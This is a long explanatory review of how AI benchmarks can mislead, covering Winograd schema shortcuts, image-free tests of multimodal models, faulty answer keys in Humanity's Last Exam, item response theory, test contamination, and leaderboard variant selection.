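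The "Google-proof" argument had considered how often one word occurs near another. A language model estimates the probability of a whole sentence, and the special word can change that estimate even if it has no particular tie to either candidate. Some sentences also failed the original standard, since Trichelair and colleagues found that simple word associations could solve 37 of the 273. In one of these, a tree crashes through a roof and the speaker has to get "it" repaired. People repair roofs far more often than they repair trees.

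In *WinoGrande*, Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) asked whether language models had acquired common sense or were exploiting accidents of the dataset. They paid online workers to write pairs of Winograd-style sentences and kept the 53,000 sentences that other workers found clear and not solvable by word association. To filter these further, they adapted a language model on 6,000 of them and used it to turn each remaining sentence into a list of numbers. They then trained 64 very simple classifiers on random samples of these lists and removed up to 500 of the sentences that at least three-quarters of the classifiers got right. They repeated this until few such sentences were left, which reduced the dataset to 12,282 sentences.

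Sakaguchi and colleagues discarded a pair of sentences in which a monkey loves balls and ignores blocks because he finds "them" exciting in one sentence and dull in the other. A classifier can work out what "them" refers to by matching "exciting" with "loved" and "dull" with "ignored", which they count as a bias in the dataset. But knowing that animals like what excites them could reasonably be called common sense, so whether a regularity is a shortcut depends on how one defines the capability.

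People got 94% on WinoGrande and the best model got 79.1%. Training on WinoGrande also produced the 90.1% on the original schemas, which Sakaguchi and colleagues took partly as a warning that the older test overstated what machines could do. By 2021 a model had reached 91.3% on WinoGrande. WinoGrande's filter often removed one sentence of a pair and left the other, so there was no longer a guarantee that clues outside the special word were useless. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) counted more than half of the filtered questions as unpaired. They also found items that word association could solve. In one, a doctor diagnoses one man with bipolar disorder and another with anxiety, and the question is which of them had terrible nerves.

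Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (*Back to Square One*, 2021) applied the missing-information test to both datasets. They deleted the two candidates, which leaves something like "doesn't fit into because it is too large", or kept only the clause with the pronoun. No reader could solve these fragments, and guessing would score 50%. A model that scored 89.7% on the intact original schemas still scored 60.7% without the candidates and 64.9% with the clause alone. On WinoGrande it scored 53% in both conditions, so the filtering had removed most of these cues. The researchers also tried giving credit only when a model got both sentences of a pair right, which lowers the score for guessing to 25%. The model's score on the intact original schemas then fell from 89.7% to 79.4%.

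These cues can lift a model from 50% to about 65%, which leaves most of the distance to 90% unexplained. Elazar and colleagues attribute much of the remaining gap to what models learn from thousands of training sentences. They tested three language models of the period without such training by hiding the special word and asking each model to restore it. All three performed at chance on pairs. GPT-3's result without task training fits this explanation less well, although GPT-3 had seen some of the questions.

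Davis and Morgenstern, two of the three designers of the Winograd Schema Challenge, later concluded with Kocijan and others that it was easy for people and easy to score, but was not an adequate test of commonsense reasoning. Their mistake, they write, was to assume that a machine must resolve pronouns in the way that people seem to. People can also use the knowledge that a large thing won't fit into a small container to follow a film, plan how to load a van or program a robot. Choosing the right noun in the trophy sentence doesn't show that a system can do any of these things. The schemas also barely tested large areas of commonsense reasoning, such as what one person believes about another's beliefs. And models that chose the right noun often couldn't pick out the correct explanation for it.

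That verdict combines two claims. The first is that success on Winograd schemas doesn't establish common sense. This is a flaw in the inference, so better models don't fix it. The second is that AI systems of the time lacked common sense. Kocijan and colleagues supported this claim with blunders by GPT-3 and other systems of the early 2020s, so it doesn't apply to current models. A model of 2026 may have a great deal of common sense, but the evidence will have to come from something other than Winograd schemas.

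Later work has weakened even the narrower claim that the schemas measure skill with pronouns. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) compares language models of up to 70 billion parameters with specialised systems for working out what pronouns refer to. The language models do better on the schemas, but the specialised systems are more accurate on certain pronouns from real text, which should not happen if both tests measure a single ability.

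*WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) reworded WinoGrande's sentences so that the blank came at the end. All ten models tested did worse. Llama 2 70B, for instance, fell from 78% to 70%. The paper found that memorised items explained little of WinoGrande scores. But rewording also changed the scoring, from the probability of the words after the blank to the probability of the answer itself, which could account for part of the drop. The models date from 2022 to 2024, so we can't tell from this result how current ones would do.

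### Checks on recent models

Researchers now apply missing-information tests mostly to models that take both text and images. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) uses four conditions: the full item, the item without its question, the item without its image, and the answer options alone. The last condition catches questions whose wrong answers are so implausible that a model can pick the right one without seeing the question.

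In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from six visual benchmarks, and four leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, kept on average 70% to 80% of their accuracy. This ratio overstates the problem because it doesn't subtract the score expected from guessing. Suppose a model gets 80% of a set of four-option questions right with images and 56% without. It has kept 70% of its score, but guessing alone would get 25%, so it has kept 31 of the 55 points above chance, or about 56%. A test of vision would still be seriously flawed if a model could keep that much without the images.

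Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on the public questions of ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark. On held-out questions, it beat every leading model that was given the X-rays, and radiologists by more than 10% on average. The model is unlikely to have memorized the test, since its base model came out a year before the benchmark.

The wording of a blind test affects its result. When researchers remove an image, they often tell the model so and ask it to guess. GPT-5.1 scored markedly lower under that instruction than when it got the same questions with no mention that the image was missing. When models weren't told, they often described an image that didn't exist and reasoned from it. A test that asks for guesses can therefore understate how well a model can score without the image.

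*Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) proposes a tougher search for shortcuts. A designer trains a blind model on the text of part of the test and scores it on the rest, rotating the parts until every question has been scored. On VSI-Bench and CV-Bench, which generate their questions from templates, this training raised a blind model's score by 17.9 and 13.1 points, so the templates contained patterns that a model could learn. The training helped little on MMMU, which requires a lot of subject knowledge. Yet GPT-4o answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions without the images. It may have known many of the answers, which would be a shortcut if the claim is about vision but a legitimate method if it is about knowledge. Removing suspect questions from VSI-Bench cut a trained blind model's score from 44.7% to 32.0%, but on MMMU it worked no better than removing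 questions at random.

A blind test that withholds every image can also miss items that need only one of them. *ASTERISM* (2026) audits 32,688 items from 19 benchmarks, most of them built to test reasoning across several images. The question alone was enough to answer 3.0% of the items, and a single image was enough for another 21.2%. The shares varied widely between benchmarks, and in MaRVL, where a system judges statements about a pair of images, one image or the question alone was enough for 55.8% of the items. A blind test of reasoning across images therefore has to withhold the images one at a time.

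Some benchmarks show little sign that a system can solve them without the target capability. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, given 522 visual tasks three times each with the images and videos removed, passed 67 at least once but only 4 every time. In one task, the question was whether a musician could reach the conductor without standing up, and the model answered no, which happened to be right. If all 67 had been coin tosses like this one, the model should have passed about ten of them all three times, so there is no sign of a group of tasks that it could reliably solve from the text. The wording did help in a few tasks, such as a question about rescue workers clearing a muddy channel, which makes a flood a good guess.

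### Is any method that works good enough?

One can object that this assumes there is only one proper way to do a task. The chess computer Deep Blue didn't choose its moves the way grandmasters do, but it could still play chess. Similarly, perhaps being able to resolve pronouns just means resolving them correctly.

Levesque and colleagues write that their challenge allows any method, and that if statistics over large bodies of text work better than explicit knowledge, "so be it". Yet in the same discussion they say that a system with statistics alone, and nothing resembling reasoning, would violate the spirit of the test. They also discuss the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment, in which a man produces perfect Chinese replies by following a rule book without understanding a word. They answer that a system that produced such complex behaviour without understanding would almost certainly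 be too large to fit into our universe. That reply is reasonable for open-ended conversation, which has far too many possible exchanges to store, but it doesn't apply to a few hundred questions with two options each.

The objection that a system's method doesn't matter is right when the claim is only about performance over a stated range. Suppose a company sells a program that works out what "it" refers to in customer reviews of kitchen equipment, and the program gets 95% right on a fresh random sample of such reviews. A buyer has no reason to care how the program does it. The same is true of Deep Blue, whose range was any legal chess position and whose method worked throughout that range.

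A claim of capability fails when it covers cases where the system's method doesn't work. The text-only model can answer ReXVQA's questions, but a doctor with a new patient doesn't know the answer yet and can't leave hints of it in the question, so the model's method is useless there. Its makers could defend the score by claiming only that the model answers questions written like those in ReXVQA, which would be true but of no interest to a hospital. Many disputes about whether a system uses the right method become disputes about where its method works, and experiments can settle those. For example, someone who claims that a system has common sense because it interprets the trophy sentence correctly is also claiming that it can reason about packing a van.

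Even a perfect score also can't establish a claim about how a model does the task, for example that it computes the syntactic structure of a sentence or reaches its diagnosis by looking at the scan. Two programs can give the same answers in different ways. The model's own explanation doesn't settle the question either, because Asadi and colleagues found that explanations of imaginary images read just like explanations of real ones. A researcher can learn more by replacing the scan with another patient's, keeping the question the same, and checking whether the diagnosis changes with the scan.

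## What makes a task challenging, and for whom?

Papers that introduce a benchmark nearly always call it challenging, a word that can mean at least four things:

- Current AI systems fail the task.
- Most people fail it.
- Experts need a long time to do it.
- It demands a high level of the target capability.

Only the last of these supports a capability claim directly. If a task demands a high level of mathematical reasoning and a system does it without a shortcut, the system has that level of reasoning. The other three can be true of tasks that demand little such reasoning. Most people can't recite the first hundred digits of pi, but doing so takes only memory. Adding up 10,000 receipts by hand would take an accountant days, though a child could do each step.

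Tasks that defeat current systems can be easy for people. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes a test in which the research group's staff laid out and labelled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, gave AI models the instruction manual, and asked at which step each part was first used. The best models got about 40% right. Informal trials suggested that people could do the task in well under half an hour.

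Failure rates and working times are still indirect evidence of what makes a task challenging. A proof may take experts six hours because it needs a long chain of reasoning, but someone has to show that experts don't spend those hours on routine algebra.

### Difficulty from the wrong source

Much of a benchmark's difficulty can come from its own defects. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, tested GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, on questions from four physics benchmarks. Physics doctoral students reviewed all 250 questions it failed. They attributed 143 of the failures to the question or its official answer, 95 to the grading and 12 to the model.

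Some questions leave out information that the answer depends on. One question in the research-level benchmark CritPt asks for the lowest energy of a grid of interacting spins but doesn't say which of two common conventions describes the spins. The two conventions give energies that differ by a factor of four. For CritPt, Ansari and colleagues asked experts to outline their own approach before reading any official solution. An expert who has to choose a convention to begin will notice that the question doesn't specify one.

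Other questions have a wrong official answer. Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 questions written by specialists, includes one about four stars that two observers see at different angles. The solver must find (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄), and the official answer was −√2. The fraction can't be negative, because no cosine is greater than 1. The official solution had the right formula but contained an error in the final arithmetic, and the correct result is 2 − √2. The surest way to catch such errors is to have someone else derive the answer. It takes less work to look for questions where several strong models give the same answer and it differs from the official one. Models can share a mistake, so experts still need to check those questions.

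Grading programs can also reject correct answers because of their format. In a problem about a rope tied around three balls, the official tension was √6P/18 and the model's answer was P/(3√6). These are equal, but the program gave the model no credit. On PRISM-Physics, one of the four benchmarks, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 13.0% with the original grading. It scored 94.6% after the team changed the grading and removed 26 of the 100 questions as faulty. Regrading a sample of rejected answers by hand would have exposed the grading errors.

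Obscure facts are a legitimate source of difficulty if the target capability is knowledge. One question in Humanity's Last Exam is how many paired tendons a certain small bone supports in a hummingbird (quoted in University of Sydney, 2026). Even someone who reasons brilliantly won't know the answer without having read the right anatomy paper. To find out whether a question is hard only because it requires an obscure fact, a tester can supply the fact and ask again.

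Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, describe another trick, which they call amalgamation. A test-maker might put ten simple additions into one item and give credit only if all ten are right. A pupil who gets each sum right 95% of the time, independently of the others, will pass the item about 60% of the time. Passing it requires no better grasp of arithmetic than a single sum does, and scoring the sums separately would show this.

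### Difficulty and discrimination

Educational testers have a statistical method, item response theory, that estimates an item's difficulty from who gets it right. In a common version, the probability that a system answers an item correctly is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the system's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination. A system whose ability equals the item's difficulty has an even chance. The larger a is, the faster that chance rises with ability.

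Two items can have the same difficulty, b = 0, but differ in discrimination, a. If a = 2, a system with ability θ = −1 succeeds 12% of the time and a system with θ = 1 succeeds 88% of the time. If a = 0.3, the figures are 43% and 57%, so results on that item are weak evidence of which system is better. Even with 100 such items, the expected gap between the two systems' scores would be only about twice its standard error.

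Ambiguous questions tend to have low discrimination, because a strong system may read them differently from their author. A wrong answer key can make the discrimination parameter, a, negative. With a = −1, the weaker system gets credit 73% of the time and the stronger one 27%, because only a mistaken answer matches the key. A test-maker with results from many systems can therefore search for items with low or negative discrimination and send them to experts.

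The formula doesn't determine which ability θ measures. A test consisting only of hummingbird questions could discriminate very well, but θ would measure knowledge of hummingbirds. The values of θ and b are also relative. Only the difference θ − b enters the formula, so adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged. Analysts have to fix the scale using the systems and items they happen to have.

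For this reason the ADeLe Team, the group behind Zhou and colleagues' paper, criticises the Epoch Capabilities Index, which applies item response theory to a collection of models and benchmarks. The scale can shift whenever someone adds new models or benchmarks, which happens every few months. The method is also circular, since an item counts as difficult because able systems fail it, and systems count as able because they pass difficult items.

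### Rating items by what they demand

ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", is an attempt to avoid this circularity by rating items without looking at which models fail them. Zhou and colleagues wrote 18 rubrics, each rating one kind of demand from 0 (none) to 5 and above, with three sample items for each level. Eleven rubrics cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning and modelling other minds, and five cover branches of knowledge. The remaining two cover volume, which reflects how long the item takes a competent person, and atypicality, which reflects how unlikely the item is to have appeared elsewhere. They rate separately how hard the answer is to guess.

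In one well-known puzzle, Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away, and the question is where Sally will look for it. The puzzle might get a 4 for modelling other minds and a 0 for quantitative reasoning.

GPT-4o rated 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. Five people also rated a sample of the items and settled on consensus ratings. GPT-4o's ratings closely matched theirs, with an average agreement of 0.86, where 1 is perfect. The researchers then ran 15 models on all the items. They defined a model's ability on a scale as the demand level at which it succeeds half the time, counting only items on which no other demand is higher than the one that scale measures.

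This makes ability depend less on the mix of items than accuracy does. Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3 on knowledge of the natural sciences and got 62% of the relevant items right. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest items would lower its accuracy to below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3 because it would succeed as often as before at each level of difficulty.

The ADeLe Team also used the ratings to compare the demands that the designers of 14 benchmarks claimed to measure with those that the items actually measured. The overlap between the two was largest for SciBench, a set of science problems, at 40%, and was zero for nine of the 14. A benchmark can have zero overlap even if its items require the claimed ability, because measuring an ability takes items at many levels of demand for it. TimeQA, for example, is about reasoning over time, but its items cover only a narrow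 range of those levels.

For each model, Zhou and colleagues also trained a simple predictor to estimate, from an item's ratings alone, how likely the model was to get it right. Given one item the model had got right and one it had got wrong, the predictor gave the first a higher chance of success 84% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. This fell to 81% on tasks that weren't in its training data and 75% on entirely new benchmarks. A language model trained to make the same predictions from the text of the questions did equally well on familiar tasks, but its score fell to 79% on new tasks and dropped sharply on new benchmarks.

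The ratings clearly capture something that makes items hard for models. It is less certain that each scale captures the ability it is named after. A rubric describes what an item demands of someone who solves it in the usual way, but a model can avoid those demands if it has a shortcut. The models in the study are also old by now (the strongest was OpenAI's o1), and the best of them still solved a fair share of the items at level 5, so current models would need harder items.

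The rubrics also don't show whether the official answer is correct. An easy question with a wrong answer key would get a low difficulty rating even if every good system failed it. Auditors could use such mismatches to find bad items.

### Choosing items because models fail them

A quicker way to make a hard benchmark is to keep only the items that current models get wrong. *Humanity's Last Exam* is the best-known example. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) invited specialists to submit questions for it and offered prizes from a $500,000 pool. Each question first went to several leading models of the time. A question with a short exact answer could proceed only if every model failed. A multiple-choice question could proceed even if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed. Contributors made over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions reached human reviewers. The reviewers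 didn't have to verify an answer fully if that would take more than five minutes.

Most of the first models tested scored below 10%. These scores made headlines, but the filter had practically guaranteed them for the models used in the filtering, regardless of what the questions required.

Such a filter also concentrates errors. Suppose contributors write 1,000 questions, of which 50 have wrong answers, and the models solve 90% of the 950 sound ones. The filter keeps the other 95 sound questions and nearly all of the 50 faulty ones, because a model that gives the true answer to a faulty question is marked wrong. About a third of the surviving questions (50 out of 145) are faulty, compared with 5% of the drafts. If the models had solved only half of the sound questions, the share would be under 10%, so the problem gets worse as models improve. If every model failed a question, its contributor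 couldn't tell from this whether the question was hard or the answer was wrong, and could win a prize either way.

Several audits have found many faults in Humanity's Last Exam, but their figures aren't directly comparable because they used different standards. In 2025 FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for literature research, examined the text-only biology and chemistry questions and estimated that published research directly contradicted about 29% (±3.7 points) of the answers. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the company combined human review with AI analysis and released a smaller, vetted set of questions. Phan and colleagues themselves report that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers overall and 18% in a health-focused subset, or 25% of that subset if one dissenting expert is enough to count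 an answer as disputed.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions. They approved 668 unchanged, repaired 1,143 and classed 689 as uncertain. Some repairs could not affect scores, because they fixed only the worked solution, which graders don't use. On text-only questions whose wording or answer did change, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52%. Across all text-only questions, seven models gained about 8 to 11.5 points. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest, with 40.4% before the corrections and 48.2% after.

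By September 2026, models were doing much better on at least one part of the exam. Ansari and colleagues tested 202 text-only physics questions, and GPT-5.6-Sol failed 98 at every attempt in a preliminary run. Reviewers judged 86 of the 98 questions faulty and attributed 4 of the other failures to grading and 8 to the model. In the main test, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 47.3% on all 202 questions and 78.7% on the 116 left after the team removed the faulty ones. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 47.0% and 75.7% on the same two sets.

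These verdicts involved some judgement. Two reviewers checked 84 of the 98 questions and disagreed on 24, which a third reviewer settled. In 13 of these disagreements, one reviewer blamed the benchmark and the other blamed the model. But even if the model was wrong in all 13, and the other verdicts stand, its errors account for at most 21 of the 98 failures.

A more serious concern is that the team audited only questions that the model had failed, so the revision removed failures but hardly any successes. GPT-5.6-Sol's average number of correct answers fell slightly, from about 96 out of 202 to 91 out of 116, so its percentage rose only because there were fewer questions. That correction is right if the removed questions were faulty, but some of the 104 unaudited questions may have wrong answer keys too.

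Not all of the remaining failures were errors in physics. One question asks for the sum of three quantities, which the model correctly worked out as 48, 16 and 128 on all four attempts. It then added 1/48, 1/16 and 1/128 instead. It deserved no credit, but its mistake was losing track of what the question asked.

### The case for and against adversarial collection

In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021), Samuel Bowman and George Dahl criticised language datasets whose makers had either filtered out items that a model could solve, as WinoGrande's did, or paid people to write items that would fool a model. They argued that this ensures low scores but obscures the abilities that the benchmark is supposed to measure.

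When a benchmark keeps only the items a particular model fails, those items are not a representative sample of the task. If the model can handle negation but not irony, the filter removes the items about negation and keeps those about irony, so the benchmark can no longer show whether a later system handles negation. Scores also depend on which model was used for filtering. A second model with equal ability but different weaknesses will do better on the remaining items, and may look like an advance.

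Defenders of adversarial collection can point out that ordinary collection isn't representative either. The workers who wrote SNLI fell into habits that let a classifier guess the label without the premise. Yixin Nie and colleagues tried to prevent this in *Adversarial NLI* (2020). Workers wrote sentences to fool a model, other people checked the labels, and the researchers then trained a stronger model. They did this for three rounds. Writers who have to beat a model can't rely on patterns that it already exploits. They also don't waste time on items that every system gets right.

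This is a good defence of adversarial collection as a way to find weaknesses. It doesn't help much with a claim about how much a system has improved, which requires items across the whole range of demands, including some that models already pass. The example of Humanity's Last Exam also suggests that test-makers should take more care in checking the items that models fail, because those are more likely to have faulty answer keys.

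Finding text questions that models fail is also becoming harder. Benchmarks have usually used text-only tasks that are easy to grade and take human experts a few hours, an approach Epoch AI considers obsolete. It suggests dropping at least one of these requirements, for instance by using images, longer tasks or answers that need human judges. Another option is to use unsolved problems, as one part of FrontierMath does. Those problems have no human score to compare with, but most other benchmarks could have one.

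### What a human baseline must report

A human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same items under stated conditions. It can support the claim that a task is hard for people or that a system does better than they do, but the result can depend heavily on the group. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, introduced by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2021). Online workers without special training scored 34.5% on it. The paper estimates expert performance at about 89.8%, though no group of experts took the test. That estimate is based on top candidates' marks in real exams where these were available, and on an educated guess elsewhere. A model that scored 60% would be far above the online workers but far below the expert estimate.

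A report should say who the people tested were, how the researchers found them, how many took part, and how many items each answered. If five experts answer 20 questions each and get 80% of them right, the margin of error is about 8 points either way if all the answers are independent. It will usually be larger, because some experts are better than others and five are too few to average this out.

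How hard a task is for people also depends on their time and tools. In the baseline for GPQA, a graduate-level science benchmark, experts in the relevant field got about 65% of questions right. People with expertise in other fields got about 34%, although they could search the web and spent over half an hour per question on average. Without those last two details, a reader couldn't tell whether they had struggled with the questions or just rushed. Pay can also lead people to rush. Someone who gets a flat fee for each question earns most by answering quickly, so a report should state the fee and any bonus for correct answers.

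Kevin Wei, Patricia Paskov and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines in *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (2025). They concluded that the usual methods were not rigorous or well documented enough to support reliable comparisons between people and models, although developers often claim that their models are superhuman.

*ReThinker* (2026), a paper on scientific reasoning, reports that human experts average above 90% on Humanity's Last Exam, but it doesn't state who the experts were, how many there were or how long they had. Phan and colleagues report no such test. The figure is also hard to reconcile with their finding that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers, since a person who disagrees with the answer key gets no credit. Because the questions cover over 100 subjects, any expert average would have to combine the scores of many specialists, each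 answering in their own field, and no single person could be expected to match it.

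## Does the score reflect the capability or preparation for the test?

Even if a benchmark's items are sound and difficult, a high score can come from preparing a system for the test. Preparation takes four main forms, which affect a capability claim differently:

- The test items were in the training data. The model may be recalling answers, so the score is weak evidence about problems it hasn't met.
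- Near copies of the items were in the training data, such as translations or the same problems with other names. The model may then cope with rewordings, but perhaps only of these problems.
- The developer trained the model on a great many tasks of the same type. The model may really be able to do new tasks of that type, but it may have learned nothing that is useful elsewhere.
- The developer tested many versions of the model and published the best result, which probably owes something to luck.

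### Test items in the training data

Developers take much of their training text from the web, where most benchmarks are also public. Even a new benchmark may contain material a model has already seen, since 38% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed reuse material from existing benchmarks or exams.

A developer can look for contamination by searching its training data for benchmark items. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 tasks generated to train models to work in a computer terminal with 3,251 items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and similar meaning. A search like this covers only the text the team added, not the data the underlying model was already trained on.

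Outsiders usually can't search the training data, but they can write a new test. The best-known example is GSM1k, a set of 1,205 problems modelled on GSM8K, which Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) introduced in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. People wrote all the problems without help from language models. Others then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded any problem where the two answers differed.

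Lower scores on GSM1k would prove little if its problems were harder, so the team matched it to GSM8K for number of steps and size of answers. People who tried to pick out the one GSM1k problem among five succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems, so the new set was, if anything, slightly easier.

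The worst models did about 8% worse on GSM1k than on GSM8K. The Phi and Mistral families did worse at almost every size, while the leading models of the time did about equally well on both sets. The leading models may still have seen GSM8K. Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. Zhang and colleagues think it more likely that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems whether or not it has seen the test. A fresh test therefore measures how much contamination inflated a score, not whether contamination occurred.

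A model whose score drops may still be able to reason. Phi-2 did 6% worse on the new problems than on GSM8K, but it still solved over half of them. A claim that it could solve many unfamiliar word problems would have been correct, even though its GSM8K score was too high.

Zhang and colleagues also measured the probability each model assigned to the text of GSM8K's test items, since training on a text should raise it. Models that assigned the items higher probability tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. One of the models with the largest drops assigned the items a fairly low probability. It had trained on feedback about individual solution steps, which might have conveyed the right reasoning without the problems themselves. The Llemma models, whose public training data includes a few GSM8K items, assigned the test text a high probability but had hardly any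 drop. So models can overfit a test without contamination, and a little contamination may not cause overfitting.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (late 2026) provides more direct evidence. It tests four public base models, which are trained to continue text but not yet to follow instructions. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base often continued with the next questions in the test set, in order and with the answers. In one programming problem, it reproduced the misspelling "examble".

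The researchers counted an item as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question, any options or context, and the official answer. ERNIE did this for 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and 80.1% of GSM8K, compared with 9.1% and 0.8% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base. The researchers then recalculated every score, counting leaked items as wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last of the four models, while DeepSeek's fell from 78.0 to 76.5.

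This correction is too harsh to estimate ability. On GSM8K it lowers ERNIE's score from 91.2% to 17.2%, but only 19.9% of the items had not leaked, so the model got about 86% of those right, compared with about 92% of the leaked ones. The 86% may be too high, because the model could have memorised some problems without reproducing them word for word. The experiment shows that ERNIE's published scores can't be taken at face value, but measuring how good it is at arithmetic would require fresh problems like those in GSM1k.

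The same paper looks for memorised tests in Kimi K3.1 Pro, a finished model. Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives a model tasks to do in a computer terminal and checks the results with hidden tests. One task is to harmonise a tune in the style of Bach. When asked to list its instructions, the model included all four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks but the instructions don't mention. An automatic judge found rules of this kind on 34 of 66 tasks, compared with 6 for the earlier Kimi K3. During ordinary attempts, it found them on 9 of 63 tasks for the new model and 1 for the old one.

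Some of these matches may not reflect preparation for the test, since a model that knows choral music might guess sensible ranges. A result from Schaeffer and Räuker's study, which this one repeats, is harder to explain away. Kimi K3.1 kept applying a hidden rule even after someone edited the task to contradict it.

### Near copies and altered tasks

Searching the training data for exact copies of test items won't catch paraphrases. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which training on rephrased test items raised a 13-billion-parameter model to GPT-4's scores. Rewording the test probably wouldn't have exposed the problem, because the model had learned from reworded items.

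A tester can instead change what the task requires. MaxxBench does this to 89 programming tasks from an existing benchmark, for instance by requiring lowercase filenames. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 83.8% of the original tasks and 68.0% of the changed ones, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 75.8% and 62.5%. These drops suggest that the models had partly learned the particular tasks, but the changes may also have made some tasks harder. Timing people on both sets, as the GSM1k team did, helps to check for this. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) warn that audits based on altered items are fragile, and that details of how an audit is carried out can produce its conclusion.

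Keeping a test private prevents both the items and paraphrases of them from entering the training data. According to Angulo and colleagues, it leaves other routes open. Suppose researchers write a private genetics test from published case reports. A model that has read the reports may remember the diagnoses without having seen a single question. Or suppose a question requires predicting which gene causes a disease, and the discovery was published before the model's training ended. A model with web access might also look up the answer during the test, so a clean benchmark doesn't guarantee a clean run. (*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) also found no sign that hiding test data protects a benchmark from saturation.)

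### Training on the type of task

A developer can prepare a model thoroughly for a benchmark without using any test items. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this "training on the test task" and don't consider it cheating. They compared 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. For the same amount of computing power, models trained after November 2023 scored on average 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than earlier ones. Around that time, developers began reporting that they mixed instructions and questions into their training text, or chose the text by its effect on benchmark scores.

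To see whether this explained the gap, the researchers gave all the models the same extra training before testing them again. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Older models improved much more than newer ones, and no statistically significant gap remained. The researchers also checked the method using only the older models. They first gave the extra training to some of them, which then outperformed the rest by a margin similar to that of the newer models. The lead disappeared once the rest received the same training.

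MMLU normally lists four answers and has the model pick one. In another experiment, the researchers gave the models only the question and checked which answer each model assigned the highest probability as a continuation. The newer models then had no significant advantage. On HellaSwag and ARC-Challenge (a set of school science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI), they had no advantage in the continuation format but a large one when the researchers listed the options. Memorised items are a poor explanation for this, because the questions were the same in both formats. Most likely, the newer models were better at multiple choice but didn't know more, so their scores can't support a claim that they had gained knowledge, which is what MMLU is supposed to test.

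The GSM8K result is less damaging, because a newer model that scores 19 points higher on word problems than an older one is better at solving them, whatever the reason. The experiment undermines the claim that the newer models were making better use of their computing power. Scores after equal training show how well a model can do with a given amount of preparation. A researcher choosing a base model to build on needs those scores, though a buyer may only want to know what the model can do now. Equal training can change the researcher's choice, since it moved models an average of 7.7 places in the GSM8K ranking, and one moved 21.

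These models are now old, and the method is hard to apply to the leading models of 2026 because outsiders usually can't retrain them and may not have task data that matches what a developer used.

### Choosing which version to report

Chatbot Arena is a website where people enter a prompt, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Each model gets a rating based on the votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants there shortly before releasing Llama 4, and that companies could withhold the ratings of variants they didn't release.

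Any rating from a limited number of votes contains random error, so the highest of several ratings tends to be too high. In symbols, if β̂₁ to β̂_N are the ratings of N equally good variants, then E[max(β̂₁, …, β̂_N)] > E[β̂ₖ] for each variant k. The researchers demonstrated this by submitting the same model twice. The copies were rated 1052 and 1069, with four models between them. Two different variants of a larger model were rated 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

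LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical copies' margins of error overlap. They do, but a developer that can publish the higher of two noisy ratings benefits from that noise. The margins were about 20 points either way, which corresponds to a standard error of about 10. With errors of that size, the highest-rated of 27 identical models would be rated about 20 points too high on average.

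The advantage from testing many variants depends on the number of votes. LMArena estimates it at about 11 points for a developer that tests 50 variants with 3,000 votes, and says it shrinks to nothing as people vote on the released model. Singh and colleagues' simulation gives much larger gains, but it isn't good evidence of the real effect. The paper reports a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another, and LMArena objects that Singh and colleagues chose the spread of ratings arbitrarily. Both sides also have an interest in the outcome, since LMArena runs the site and several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, whose models compete on it.

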